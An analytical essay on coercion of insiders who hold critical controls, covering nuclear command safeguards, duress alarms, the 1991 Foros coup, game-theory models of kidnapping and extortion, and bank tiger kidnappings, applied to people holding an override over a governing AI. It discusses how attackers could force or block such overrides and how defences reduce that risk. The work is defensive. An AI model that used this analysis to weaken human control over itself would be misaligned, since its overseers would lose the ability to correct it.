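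A lock that needs a code from outside also adds a way to block a legitimate order. For decades American missile submarines had no such lock, because a crew cut off by an enemy's first strike might never receive the code. The navy accepted that a submarine's officers could physically launch without permission, and relied on rules requiring several of them to cooperate.

### Screening for reliability

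In its 1996 safety rules, the U.S. Department of Defense made reliability screening a condition of physical access to nuclear weapons. The screening covers medical and psychological history, drinking, drugs and conduct, and supervisors keep watching for changes after someone qualifies. For civilian reactors, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors* similarly obliges operators to monitor the "initial and continuing trustworthiness and reliability" of people who can enter sensitive areas without an escort.

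These measures target insiders who are, or might become, unstable or disloyal. They can reduce blackmail, because a background check may find the debts or secrets that would make someone vulnerable to it. They do much less against hostage-taking, because a kidnapper exploits an employee's love for their children, which no test of character counts as a fault. Continuous monitoring might catch a sudden change in behaviour, but only if the employee can't hide it and a colleague reports it before the attacker's deadline.

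### Duress alarms at guarded sites

Duress alarms are the one control in this group that deals with coercion by name. The main federal rule is the Code of Federal Regulations' *Fixed site physical protection systems, subsystems, components, and procedures*, which in its July 2026 version covers licensed sites holding uranium or plutonium that could be used in a bomb. It requires the following:

- Every staffed entry point in the outer barrier, every patrol and guard station inside it, and both of the site's alarm stations must have a duress alarm.
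- Each alarm must register in two separate stations with someone always on duty, so that an attacker can't silence it with a single act.
- The system must show what kind of alarm it is and where it came from, and must give a warning if it fails or someone tampers with it.
- Staff must test the duress alarms at the start of every security shift.

The government's own nuclear sites follow a different order, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Physical Protection Program* (2021), which has more rules on keeping duress alarms secret. A guard must be able to set off the duress alarm as unobtrusively as practicable. It sounds in both alarm stations but not at the guard's own post, where an attacker might hear it. If attackers seize one alarm station, its duress alarm sounds in the other. Staff must test the system weekly.

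These arrangements avoid several mistakes SOE made with its radio agents. Raising the alarm takes one simple action, and someone is always on duty to receive it and respond. The equipment is also tested regularly, so staff have less excuse for blaming a real alarm on a fault.

But the rules protect guards, alarm operators and patrols, whom an attacker would confront on the way in. They do not require a duress alarm for a chemist or an engineer whose family is being held ten miles away. Even if that employee found a way to raise the alarm, the response force would be at the plant, ten miles from the hostages.

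The rule for power reactors requires guards to be able to communicate continuously with the alarm stations, and it puts the officer who controls the last entry point behind bullet-resisting walls with a means of calling for help. It doesn't mention duress alarms. It imposes a two-person rule in the most sensitive areas, but only after "a site-specific credible threat or other credible information". An employee whom a kidnapper has frightened into silence won't give the plant that information.

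### One person at the top

In the United States these controls apply to everyone who handles a nuclear weapon or passes on an order, but the president alone decides whether to use one. No law requires the agreement of the defence secretary, the generals or Congress. The president proves his or her identity with codes from a card, military officers check the codes, and launch crews authenticate the order they receive. These steps confirm that the order is genuine, but none of them checks whether the president is sane, sober or free. No duress code for a president is publicly known.

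In 1973, while training to launch Minuteman missiles, Major Harold Hering asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him. In 2017 Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded America's nuclear forces, told a Senate committee that officers could refuse an illegal order. This offers some protection, but an order given to save a hostage could look legal to the officers who received it.

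The usual argument for sole authority is speed, because missiles could arrive within half an hour and a president might have only minutes to decide. Requiring a second person's consent would also give an enemy another person to kill or cut off. As a compromise, Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman of Columbia University proposed in 2018 that, unless the country was under attack, the defence secretary would have to certify that a launch order was valid and the attorney general that it was legal. Their proposal was about a reckless president, but two officials who had to speak to the president first might also notice signs of coercion.

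For now, the main protection against coercing a president is the Secret Service, which physically guards the president and the president's immediate family. This works as long as the guards are loyal. No rule for nuclear sites extends the same protection to ordinary staff.

### Foros, August 1991

In August 1991 the people who guarded the Soviet president helped imprison him. Mikhail Gorbachev was on holiday at Foros, on the Crimean coast, and a treaty giving more power to the Soviet republics was due to be signed on August 20. On August 18 five military and state officials arrived to win him over, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *The August Coup*. The National Security Archive (2011) identifies the plot's leaders as the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, and the chairman of the KGB, Vladimir Kryuchkov. The KGB ran both the president's bodyguard and his telephones.

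Gorbachev's "nuclear briefcase", a portable terminal for authorising a nuclear strike, was in a guesthouse about a hundred metres from his own. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) gives the fullest account of what happened to it and translates testimony that prosecutors gathered about the coup. The three officers on watch took orders only from the president, but KGB guards decided who could enter or leave the grounds.

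At 4:32 that afternoon, all their regular lines and the television went dead. They could still reach the local exchange by radio telephone, but it reported "a breakdown" and soon stopped answering. Valentin Varennikov, a general in the plot, told the watch commander that the lines had been cut off intentionally for 24 hours and that the president knew about it. The commander then tried his direct line to Gorbachev, but it was also dead.

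Headquarters in Moscow noticed the break almost at once. Viktor Boldyrev, who commanded the unit responsible for the president's terminal, heard about it soon after five. He asked for an explanation and, according to The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?*, went home as usual. The next morning his staff told him that a rock slide had cut the cable, but he had already heard on the radio that an emergency committee had taken power, and he drew his own conclusion. As in London in 1942, the warning arrived promptly and somebody gave an innocent explanation for it.

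The relief crew tried to take over that morning, but KGB border guards turned them away. By two in the afternoon the officers on watch had left the dacha with the briefcase. That evening, with the terminal's memory erased, they flew to Moscow in the president's plane and handed the briefcase to the General Staff. Gorbachev did not get his link back until he returned to Moscow early on August 22.

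The plotters had thus needed neither a code nor Gorbachev's cooperation to take away his power to authorise a strike, but they did not gain a recognised power to authorise one themselves. Under Soviet rules, a spare briefcase would have gone to the vice-president, Gennady Yanaev, if Gorbachev had died or left office. Tsypkin finds no evidence that Yanaev received it. Only the military could activate the briefcase, and the commanders of the rocket forces, the navy and the air force doubted that the coup would last. Tsypkin reports, citing well-informed sources, that these three agreed to keep the plotters from issuing commands to the nuclear forces.

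Accounts conflict on three points:

- **Whether the plotters held the codes.** In the week after the coup, Time's *Where Was the Black Box?* reported that they had held them for 76 hours, relying on a member of the Russian delegation that brought Gorbachev home. The later testimony undermines this, since the briefcase stayed with its officers for most of the first day and then travelled with its memory wiped.
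- **Who disabled the other briefcases.** Yazov had one, and so did Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff. Moiseyev told an Italian newspaper that he had made all three useless by changing the codes. Tsypkin credits operators in Moscow with deactivating the remaining two, and counts Moiseyev among the coup's supporters. The Los Angeles Times (1991) first made the same charge, then ran a correction saying that nobody had established it and that Gorbachev denied it. Moiseyev had good reason to stress his part in keeping the weapons safe.
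- **Whether the arsenal still worked.** Boldyrev told the prosecutors that without the president's terminal the whole command system was disabled. Valentin Stepankov, one of those prosecutors, concluded that the generals and the KGB had been in control throughout and never needed the president's approval.

Stepankov's version fits the evidence better. Yuri Maslyukov, who oversaw the Soviet arms industry, also said that the General Staff could retaliate without the president, and Boldyrev would hardly have gone home if he had thought the country defenceless. Western analysts quoted by The Moscow Times explain the difference by distinguishing authorising controls such as the briefcase, which only give permission to fire, from enabling controls, which make firing physically possible.

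Either version would be a problem for an override. If Boldyrev was right, seizing one man disabled the whole system. If Stepankov was right, the system could work without him, so his consent was no safeguard. National Security Archive (2021) documents show that the American senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev about nuclear control on September 2 and was not reassured.

Russia later reorganized the president's guards but, as far as Tsypkin could tell in 2004, kept the same command system. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, broke up the KGB, and his successor, Vladimir Putin, kept the presidential bodyguard and telephone lines outside the main security service, in an agency answering only to him. This makes it harder for one secret-police chief to do what Kryuchkov did, but it also puts the same people in charge of the president's safety and communications.

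### The camera outside a house in Flanders

In late 2015, Belgian police found a film that pointed to a different target, a nuclear official at home. They were searching for accomplices in the Paris attacks of November 13, which had killed 130 people. In February 2016, a spokesman for the federal prosecutor confirmed to CNN (2016) that investigators had about ten hours of surveillance video of a senior nuclear official, whom he would not name. The date of filming was unknown.

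The Belgian broadcaster VRT NWS reported in *Terrorist suspects filmed nuclear exec's home* that the filmed house belonged to the director of the nuclear research centre at Mol. Investigators recognised the street partly from a passing bus, and discovered that somebody had tried to destroy the film. According to the Center for Public Integrity (2016), an American investigative news organisation, police found the film in a home rented by Mohamed Bakkali, whom they had arrested on suspicion of helping to plan the attacks. Security cameras in the director's neighbourhood had recorded two people taking a video camera from a bush at night and driving off without headlights.

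The Anchorage Daily News (2016) reported that the authorities believed those two were Ibrahim and Khalid El Bakraoui, the brothers who carried out suicide bombings in Brussels that March. A spokesman for the prosecutor's office told the Center for Public Integrity that he could not confirm this.

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, wrote in *Belgium Highlights the Nuclear Terrorism Threat and Security Measures to Stop it* (2016) that "we don't know yet" what the film was for, but called it an "obvious possibility" that the cell had meant to kidnap the official or his family and force him to help. A spokeswoman for Belgium's nuclear regulator said she could imagine such a plan. The Italian news agency AGI (2016) reported that investigators had been considering a more specific version since February, in which the cell would seize the physicist and his family and make him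 take the attackers inside.

The inference is reasonable, because ten hours of film of a house would show an attacker when people came and went, but nothing about the defences at Mol. However, the film could also help someone plan a murder, and no one has reported a written plan or a confession. The supposed goal is equally unclear. Several news reports suggested radioactive material for a dirty bomb. Bunn thought this unlikely, because hospitals and industrial sites have such material and guard it less well. He took the centre's highly enriched uranium, which was enough for several nuclear bombs, more seriously as a possible target.

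Belgium responded by posting soldiers at its reactors, tightening access, strengthening protection against insiders and, after the Brussels bombings, sending non-essential staff away from nuclear sites. These are sensible measures against an attack on a plant, but none of them, at least as Bunn lists them, protects an official's house.

### Coercion as one motive among several

The International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, first published guidance on insider threats in 2008 and revised it in 2020. The guidance lists coercion as a possible motive, alongside ideology, money, personal grievances and psychological problems. It recommends much the same measures whatever the motive, including checks on trustworthiness, limits on access, surveillance and the two-person rule.

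Sites have good reason to treat the motives together, because they often can't tell them apart. In August 2014 somebody with inside access drained the lubricant from a turbine at Belgium's Doel 4 reactor, causing damage that Bunn puts at $100 million to $200 million. Two years later the authorities still didn't know who had done it or why. A measure that worked against only one motive might not have prevented the sabotage.

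But a common list of measures doesn't account for the fact that a coerced employee, unlike a disloyal one, usually wants the plot to fail, provided the hostages survive. Such a person would gladly help the defenders if there were a safe way to do it. There is no disloyalty for screening to detect, but a secret signal and a plan to protect the hostages could make them the site's best source of warning.

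Bunn and the political scientist Scott Sagan argued in a 2014 guide to insider threats that no background check or monitoring programme can stop people from acting to protect their families, however reliable they were when hired. They also warned against assuming that colleagues will recognise and report signs of trouble.

The controls that hold up best under this criticism work whatever the insider's motive. At sites under the federal rule for bomb-usable material, everyone leaving a storage or processing area must go through at least two separate searches. Teams of two or more people who have no access to the area must search whatever comes out, including the rubbish. A father trying to save his daughter would have as much trouble getting uranium through these searches as a thief would. But searches wouldn't stop a coerced override holder, who would only have to give an order.

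## 1960 to 2006: the theory of threats and hostages

A kidnapper gains little by frightening an employee who can't get uranium past the searches. The American economist Thomas Schelling built a general theory of threats around cases like this in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. Schelling (1980) argues that in bargaining "weakness is often strength", because there is no point in threatening someone who has lost the power to give in.

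In Schelling's examples, a man could evade extortion by getting a court to impound his assets, or by breaking the hand he signs cheques with. An old English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates. This seems harsh on the victims, but it gave pirates less reason to demand tribute. Some trucks carried signs saying that the driver had no control over the alarm and locks. Schelling also includes the time lock on bank vaults.

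The secret ballot protects voters in another way, by preventing them from proving how they voted. A voter can still do what a threatener wants, but the threatener can't base any punishment on his vote. Secrecy has to be compulsory, since anyone free to show a ballot paper could be pressured to show it. Schelling's remarks on bribery imply a way round this. A briber who can't see how people vote can pay them if the right candidate wins, and a threatener could punish them if the wrong one does. A secret vote among seven override holders would hide who had voted for a stop order, but not that the order had passed.

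### Real, visible and early

This kind of weakness protects someone only if the loss of power is real. Schelling imagines a man who would pay $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. He makes a binding bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and shows the seller the contract. But the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, so the bet only changes who has to be persuaded. Coded locks on nuclear weapons similarly move the danger from the soldiers to headquarters, and an override holder who handed his key to a trustee would move the danger to the trustee's family.

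The attacker must also be able to see the loss of power. At Northfield, Joseph Heywood's claim that he couldn't open the safe didn't protect him, because the robbers didn't believe it. The attacker must also know about the loss before making the threat. Schelling remarks that being out of town when the messenger arrives does no good if the sender has already committed himself to the threat. In that case the attacker gets nothing and the victim suffers anyway.

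Schelling mentions a milder version in a footnote. Employers can rotate watchmen or assign them in random pairs, which protects the watchmen from threats as well as bribes. Any watchman could still give in, but outsiders don't know in advance which one is worth threatening.

### Selten's kidnapping game

Attackers have a difficulty of their own. Once a family has refused to pay, killing the hostage gains the kidnapper nothing, so the family has some reason to think the threat is empty. The German economist Reinhard Selten, who credited Schelling with showing how much depends on the ability to make commitments, addressed this in a mathematical model in 1976. Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017), in *Kidnapping Model*, set out Selten's game before extending it. The players are a kidnapper and the hostage's family, and they move in this order:

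1. The kidnapper decides whether to take a hostage. If not, the game ends.
2. The kidnapper demands a ransom, *D*.
3. The family offers an amount *C*, anywhere from nothing to *D*.
4. The kidnapper may kill the hostage irrationally because the offer is too low. The chance of this is *a*(1 − *C*/*D*), where *a* is a fixed number between 0 and 1. It is zero if the family offers everything, and *a* if it offers nothing.
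5. If that doesn't happen, the kidnapper makes a calculated choice between releasing the hostage for *C* and killing the hostage.
6. The police catch the kidnapper with probability *q*. If he has taken a ransom, the family gets it back.

| Outcome | Kidnapper | Family |
|---|---|---|
| No kidnapping | 0 | 0 |
| Hostage released, kidnapper escapes | *C* | −*C* |
| Hostage released, kidnapper caught | −*X* | 0 |
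| Hostage killed, kidnapper escapes | −*Y* | −*W* |
| Hostage killed, kidnapper caught | −*Z* | −*W* |

*W* is the family's loss if the hostage dies, *X* is the penalty for a kidnapper who releases the hostage, and *Z* is the penalty for one who kills the hostage. *Z* is at least as large as *X*.

Selten solved the game by working backwards. A calculating kidnapper always releases the hostage, because killing brings no money and can only make things worse for him. The threat therefore depends entirely on *a*. If the family were sure that the kidnapper was rational, it would pay nothing.

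The family pays in full as long as the demand is no higher than

*D* = [*a*/(1 + *a*)] × [*W*/(1 − *q*)].

The kidnapper's best demand is the highest one the family will meet in full. If he asks for more, the family offers only part of it, and the offer shrinks as the demand grows.

Suppose that *a* is 0.5, *W* is 100 and *q* is 0.3. The kidnapper's best demand is then about 47.6, which the family pays. If he demanded 100, the family would offer only about 21, and the hostage would have a 39% chance of dying. With a demand of 47.6, he keeps the money 70% of the time, for an average of 33.3, and has a 30% chance of the penalty *X*. He therefore gains on average from kidnapping if *X* is below about 111.

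Suppose better policing raises the chance of capture to 50%. The best demand rises to 66.7, because the family is more likely to get its money back and so will pay more. The kidnapper is also more likely to lose the money, and the two effects cancel exactly, so he still keeps 33.3 on average. But he now faces the penalty *X* half the time, so kidnapping is worthwhile only if *X* is below 66.7. Rising ransom demands after a police crackdown therefore do not prove that the crackdown has failed.

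Selten assumed that the police are equally likely to catch the kidnapper whether or not the hostage dies. Iqbal and colleagues use two separate chances, *q*₀ after a release and *q*₁ after a killing. They also let the family suffer more if the killer stays free (*W*₁) than if the police catch him (*W*₂). The best demand becomes

*D* = [*a*/(1 + *a*)] × [(1 − *q*₁)*W*₁ + *q*₁*W*₂]/(1 − *q*₀).

Catching more killers now lowers the ransom instead of raising it. With *W*₁ at 100, *W*₂ at 80 and the other numbers as before, raising *q*₁ from 0.3 to 0.9 lowers the best demand from 44.8 to 39.0. Iqbal and colleagues conclude that police should put extra resources into cases where the hostage has died. The result is weak support for that policy, because at the best demand the family pays and nobody dies, so *q*₁ affects the result only through the comfort a family would take in seeing a killer caught.

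Their more worrying result is that even a calculating kidnapper may prefer to kill the hostage if doing so makes him much less likely to get caught, perhaps because the hostage was the main witness. Schelling had noticed the same problem. A kidnapper may want to release his prisoner, and the prisoner may gladly promise silence, but they may find no way to make the promise binding. So even if an override holder gave in to save his daughter, the kidnapper might still kill her.

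### A bribe or a bullet

Selten's kidnapper can use only threats. Colombian drug cartels offered judges and other officials a choice of *plata* or *plomo* (silver or lead), meaning a bribe or a bullet. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models what happens when a pressure group can use both bribes and threats.

Suppose an official earns 100, and the guilt and risk of doing the group a corrupt favour would be as bad for him as losing 30. The group offers a bribe of 10 and threatens harm worth 20. If he gives in, he ends up with 100 + 10 − 30, or 80. If he refuses, he has 100 − 20, which is also 80. The bribe and the threatened harm need only add up to 30, so a group that can make threats can pay a smaller bribe than one that can only bribe.

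In an earlier stage of the model, people decide whether to seek public office. When the group can make threats, anyone who could earn more than 80 in a private job stays out. If the group could only bribe, it would have to pay the full 30, the official would end up with 100, and people who could earn up to 100 elsewhere would still apply. The model therefore predicts that threats drive the most able candidates away from office, even though the group only wanted to influence whoever held it.

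People deciding whether to hold an override would probably care more about the danger to their relatives than about earnings. Those with young children might refuse to serve, as might those who had seen what such threats can do. The people still willing would include some who were brave and public-spirited, but also some who wanted the power badly enough to accept the risk.

Choosing more scrupulous officials helps only partly. They are more reluctant to grant the favour, so some groups stop pressing for it. But according to the model's equations, the rest will offer larger bribes and make worse threats.

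The equations also support Schelling on the value of being unable to comply. In the model, the official sometimes can't do the favour, for reasons the group can't see. The group then has to carry out its threat and gains nothing, whereas it pays a bribe only when it gets the favour. The group therefore relies less on threats when officials are more often unable to comply.

A group pressures an official only if the favour it wants is worth more than the pressure costs. Dal Bó and colleagues therefore find that reducing the resources an official controls can stop threats and attract better candidates. But they acknowledge that greater freedom to act might also attract able people. An override with very little power would be of little use in an emergency.

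Their best example of how little it can take to make threats work comes from June 2002, when the Colombian guerrilla group FARC told 463 mayors to resign or risk kidnapping or assassination. Two months later, it had killed two mayors, and 222 of the 463 had resigned. The guerrillas needed only resignations, so they didn't have to make anyone sign anything. An attacker who wanted to prevent an override could use the same method.

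More recent evidence comes from Italy, where the law gives mayors and other municipal executives 28.6% more pay once a town has over 5,000 residents. The economists Massimo Pulejo and Pablo Querubín compared towns just above and just below that line. According to the American Economic Association's *Curbing the influence of criminals on public officials* (2026), the better-paid executives were less corrupt in awarding contracts but 6.3 percentage points more likely to suffer a criminal attack between 2014 and 2020. The simplest version of the bribe-or-bullet model doesn't predict this, because in that version the official keeps his wage whether or not he gives in. But if taking a bribe puts his job at risk, a better-paid official has more to lose and costs more to bribe, which makes threats relatively more attractive. High salaries for override holders could likewise make them harder to bribe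 while giving attackers more reason to threaten them.

### Refusing all concessions

A government that vows never to bargain with hostage-takers is using Schelling's idea, but it meets his conditions poorly. The United States adopted its policy in March 1973, after the group Black September seized two American diplomats in Khartoum. President Nixon, asked about the demands at a press conference, said that the country would not give in to blackmail. Hours later the gunmen killed both diplomats and a Belgian official. Brian Michael Jenkins, who began studying hostage-taking for RAND in 1972 and later worked on many kidnappings, traces the general policy to Nixon's answer, not to any review of the alternatives, in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (2018).

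A government that vows to make no concessions for hostages can still make them. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to get American hostages out of Lebanon. Kidnappers may not believe such a vow, and some have never heard of it. Others don't care, because they want publicity, a concession from another government, or a ransom from the hostage's employer.

There is some evidence that giving in to kidnappers encourages more kidnapping. Brazil freed 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador in 1969. After guerrillas seized the German and Swiss ambassadors in 1970, it freed 40 for the German and 70 for the Swiss. *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) uses a statistical model to estimate how kidnappers' successes affected later kidnappings, with countries grouped by how often they made concessions.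 It found that these successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group, and 26% to 57% more from 1978 to 2013.

Comparisons between countries provide evidence on the other side. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) counted 1,185 Western hostages taken by terrorists, militants and pirates since 2001, and found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken. The United States, which refuses to pay, had the most, with 225. Italy had 148, France, which has paid ransoms, had 143, and Britain, which also refuses, had 137. But jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from European Union countries other than Britain, compared with only 33% of the British and 25% of the Americans. Some of that gap may reflect the groups' particular hatred of Britain and the United States.

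The two studies conflict less than they seem to. New America's totals depend heavily on how many of a country's citizens live and work in dangerous places. Brandt and colleagues look at what happens after kidnappers get what they want, which is closer to the real question. But kidnappers often seize whoever is at hand and may not know the victim's nationality. Jenkins seems right that the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusing them deters it. He finds that catching kidnappers and breaking up their gangs reduces kidnapping most.

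Some countries have gone further and banned ransom payments, much as the English law banned tribute to pirates. According to Jenkins, bans in Colombia and Italy had little apparent effect on kidnapping. Chatham House's *‘We do not negotiate with terrorists’* points out that where paying is illegal, families lose the state's support and are less likely to report a kidnapping. A law that punished coerced override holders for complying could do the same harm, because a holder who had decided to save his child would have one more reason to hide the kidnapping from the colleagues who could cancel his order.

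### Where an override differs from a ransom

The family in Selten's model can haggle over the ransom because money can be divided into any amount. Schelling warned that economic examples give a misleading picture of bargaining because some acts can't be divided this way. A revision order is one such act, so a holder can't offer a kidnapper part of one.

This worsens the victim's position. If the family in the earlier example had to pay everything or nothing, it would pay as long as (1 − *q*)*D* was less than *aW*, or up to 71.4 instead of 47.6. Kidnapping would then be profitable at any penalty below about 167, compared with 111 when the family can bargain.

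The family also pays a ransom with its own money, whereas the harm from a forced revision falls mostly on other people. A father who signs one saves his daughter, and his own share of the harm may be no greater than anyone else's. He may care about everyone else, but a design that relies on this requires him to sacrifice her for strangers. The police can return a ransom, but they can't simply restore what he gave up if the revision has already changed who controls them.

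A ransom is also limited by what the family can or will pay. A revision order that hands over a country has no such limit, and that prize could far outweigh any punishment a court can impose.

In Selten's model, a kidnapper faces the same chance of capture whatever he gets. But an attacker who gains control of a governing AI might never face a court. Jenkins found that catching kidnappers was the best remedy for ordinary kidnapping, but in that case it would deter only attackers who expected to fail.

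### When an attack pays

An attack on an override is worthwhile to a calculating attacker if the chance of success times the prize exceeds the expected cost. Let *s* be the chance of success, *B* the value of the prize to the attacker, and *K* the cost of mounting the attack. As before, *q* is the chance of capture and *X* the penalty. If only a failed attacker faces punishment, the attack pays when

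*sB* > *K* + (1 − *s*)*qX*.

Suppose that the attack costs 10 to mount, the penalty is 100 and the police catch 90% of those who fail. For a prize of 50, the attacker would need at least a 71% chance of success. For a prize of 10,000, a chance of about 1% would be enough, and doubling the penalty would raise that only to about 1.9%. Deterring an attacker with a 10% chance of winning the larger prize would take more than twelve times the original penalty. No legal system can go much beyond life imprisonment or death, and neither threat deters someone who expects to die in the attempt.

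Defences that reduce *s* or *B* are therefore preferable. If holders really cannot comply, *s* is zero and no prize is large enough to make the attack worthwhile. Requiring several holders to agree lowers *s* and raises *K*, but a rich attacker may not mind the extra expense, and *s* stays above zero as long as the attacker might be able to reach enough of them. A delay lowers *s* only if someone who is still free notices the coercion and can cancel the order.

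Limits on what an order can do reduce *B*. A revision that could change only a few specified rules, or that lapsed unless a different group renewed it, would be worth much less to an attacker than one that could abolish the override. If other people can reverse a forced revision, the attacker also loses the immunity that winning would have brought. The expected cost then rises to *K* + *qX*, and the ordinary threat of prison matters again. Dal Bó and colleagues' argument for giving officials less discretion also supports such limits.

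However, the attacker acts on his own estimate of *s*, which may be wrong. A secret defence can defeat an attack without deterring the attacker from taking someone's child hostage. The existence of a defence should therefore be public, even if some details, such as a duress code, have to stay secret. Publicity may still fail to deter an overconfident attacker.

An attacker who wants to prevent an override is harder to stop this way, because the holder can comply by doing nothing, and no lock can prevent that. It helps to have enough other holders who can act without the threatened one, but this requires a lower threshold, which also makes it easier to force an order through. Limiting what an order can do eases this trade-off, because a forced order then does less harm. A stop order that expires after a week unless renewed could reasonably require fewer holders than a permanent revision.

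## 1970s to 2010: bank employees' families, silent alarms and dual control

Tiger kidnapping defeats a time lock because the gang holds the employee's family until the lock opens in the morning. The earliest recorded case dates from 1972. The name came into use in the 1980s and refers to how gangs stalk their victims before the kidnapping.

Hostage-takers have also forced employees to carry out bombings rather than thefts. In October 1990 the Irish Republican Army (IRA), which was fighting British rule in Northern Ireland, took workers' families hostage and made the workers drive car bombs to three British military sites. The Associated Press reported that six soldiers and a chef died.

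IFSEC Insider's *Eye of the tiger* (2008), a trade article based on research by the security consultancy Control Risks, explains why banks' older defences did badly. Gangs ignored the locks and concentrated on what the article calls the human "key". They usually chose supervisors and office managers rather than the most senior executives, who seldom handle cash, and they watched their targets for a long time before acting. Where a safe needed two people, the gang looked for someone who could talk a colleague into helping.

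Banks call the two-person rule dual control. A gang can get round it by having one coerced employee deceive the other, or by taking both employees' families hostage.

### Northern Bank, December 2004

On the evening of Sunday, December 19, 2004, men dressed as police officers came to the isolated County Down house of Kevin McMullan, an assistant manager at Northern Bank's cash centre in Belfast. The centre's underground vault supplied 95 branches and hundreds of cash machines. The men told McMullan that a relative had died in a road accident, and once inside, they put a gun to his head. According to The Irish Times' *Northern Bank official tells of threats to kill wife*, he later testified that they threatened to shoot his wife, Kyran, if anything went wrong. They blindfolded her and drove her away.

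Other members of the gang took over the home of McMullan's 23-year-old colleague Chris Ward, about 20 miles away in west Belfast. They guarded his parents, his brother and his brother's girlfriend there, and brought Ward to McMullan's house.

The vault had one managerial and one supervisory key holder, and for Monday's late shift these were McMullan and Ward. John O'Connor, a former Scotland Yard commander, told the Associated Press the next day that the gang had probably picked them because there were "two lots of combinations on the vault". O'Connor was judging from outside, but later testimony about the two key holders supports him. Dual control meant that the gang needed a second set of guards. O'Connor estimated that the gang had more than a dozen members, with at least four watching each family.

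The gang let both men go to work at noon on Monday and gave them orders by mobile phone. That evening Ward carried about £1 million out of the building in a bag, handed the bag to a man at a bus stop, and went back inside. According to the Associated Press' *$42 Million Bank Robbery in Northern Ireland*, this was a trial run. The gang sent its van only after deciding that nobody had told the police.

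McMullan and Ward then loaded crates of banknotes onto trolleys, hid them under office furniture and empty boxes, and told the guards they were clearing out rubbish. The gang had warned McMullan that he would have to be "a fantastic actor". The Independent's *Man cleared of £26.5m bank robbery* (2008) reports that a guard came over to chat while McMullan stood beside two trolleys holding millions of pounds. The guards let the van into the loading bay, and it left full and came back about an hour later for more.

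The two men locked up, set the alarms and drove to Ward's house, where the captors were still guarding his family. The gang had ordered the two men not to call the police until 11 p.m. At about that time, Kyran McMullan, whom the gang had left in a forest in near-freezing weather, reached a house and raised the alarm, three hours after the van had left.

The gang had taken £26.5 million. The police and the British and Irish governments blamed the IRA, which denied it. Courts later convicted several people of related crimes, including money laundering, but nobody of the robbery itself. When the trial judge remarked to McMullan that real robbers don't need dynamite, he answered that they just need to take someone's wife away from them.

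A trial run like this one could reveal that a victim had sent a secret signal. If Ward had warned the police and they had followed the man at the bus stop too closely, the gang would have known before it risked the van, while it still held both families. An attacker could test an override holder in the same way, by demanding a small, harmless order first and watching what followed. Whoever receives a duress signal would have to let the small order go through as if nothing were wrong.

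Afterwards, Northern Bank made most of the stolen money much harder to spend. It printed its own notes, and £16.5 million of the haul was in new ones whose serial numbers it knew. It published the numbers and soon announced that it would replace all its notes. The gang also had about £10 million in used notes and other cash that nobody could trace, so one money-laundering expert went too far in calling the haul worthless.

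### A victim on trial

In November 2005 police arrested Ward on suspicion of being the gang's inside man. They held him for more than a week, the longest that Northern Ireland's police had ever kept a suspect without charge, according to The Irish Times' *Bank employee release refused*. At one hearing on extending his detention, the judge sent Ward and his solicitor out for about ten minutes and considered secret information in their absence. In *Ward v Police Service of Northern Ireland* (2007), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that this was lawful. The bank dismissed Ward, according to Slugger O'Toole's *Northern Bank robbery trial collapses* (2008).

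The prosecution's main claim was that Ward had manipulated the staff rota to put himself on the late shift that Monday. During his trial in the autumn of 2008, prosecutors accepted that managers had changed the rota by chance. They offered no further evidence, and the judge acquitted him. His solicitor had told Village that the only evidence against Ward was that he worked for the bank and had moved the money (*'No evidence' against final man accused of Northern Bank robbery*). Ward complained that the police had held him for longer than the gang had held his family.

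McMullan had moved the same money, and the judge told him that the public should be grateful to him and his wife. An accomplice posing as a victim does much the same things as a real victim, so police have to consider both possibilities. In this case they also had to work out how the gang knew who the second key holder would be. McMullan insisted, according to the Irish Examiner's *Seized banker denies knowing keyholder rota*, that he hadn't known himself until the gang brought Ward to his house. No trial has established how the gang found out.

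An override holder who expected to be treated like Ward might hide the coercion even after the hostages were safe and colleagues could still reverse the order. A duress signal would help because it would leave a record that the holder had asked for help before the order took effect, which an accomplice would be reluctant to do because it could ruin the plot.

### Tonbridge and Dublin

The Securitas depot in Tonbridge, in the south-east of England, stored and sorted banknotes around the clock. The company had trained its manager, Colin Dixon, to vary his route to work and keep his address from colleagues. It had also taught him to stay in his car if police stopped him and follow them to a station. On February 21, 2006, two men in uniform pulled him over in what looked like an unmarked police car. He got out when they told him to, and they handcuffed him. The men then told his wife that he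 had been in a crash, and took her and their young child.

At 1:21 the next morning Dixon rang the depot's bell with a gang member in police uniform beside him. An inexperienced operator let them in without asking why the manager had come back at night. Dixon, whose wife and child were in the back of the gang's lorry, urged the 14 workers to cooperate as the gang tied them up.

Nobody pressed an alarm, although the bank that built the depot had chosen the site because it was close to three police stations that never shut. The robbers left at 2:44 with almost £53 million, in Britain's largest cash robbery, and the staff called the police half an hour later. One worker, ordered to drive a power lifter, had resisted by repeatedly crashing it and finally wedging it where it blocked the loading. The gang had to carry money by hand, and left £154 million behind because it had no way of taking it.

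The Tonbridge gang had an inside man, Emir Hysenaj, who got a job at the depot through an agency and filmed the interior with a camera hidden in his belt. Unlike the Belfast police, the detectives could prove there was an inside man, and Hysenaj went to prison.

On February 27, 2009, a gang robbed the Bank of Ireland in Dublin by coercing Shane Travers, a 24-year-old junior employee. They held his girlfriend and two other people hostage and sent him to fetch €7.6 million from the bank's cash centre. Ireland's justice minister, Dermot Ahern, complained that the bank had not followed the agreed procedures for alerting the police. The procedures were meant for this kind of crime, but following them meant risking three people's lives on a promise that the police would be careful.

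### Silent alarms and time-delay safes

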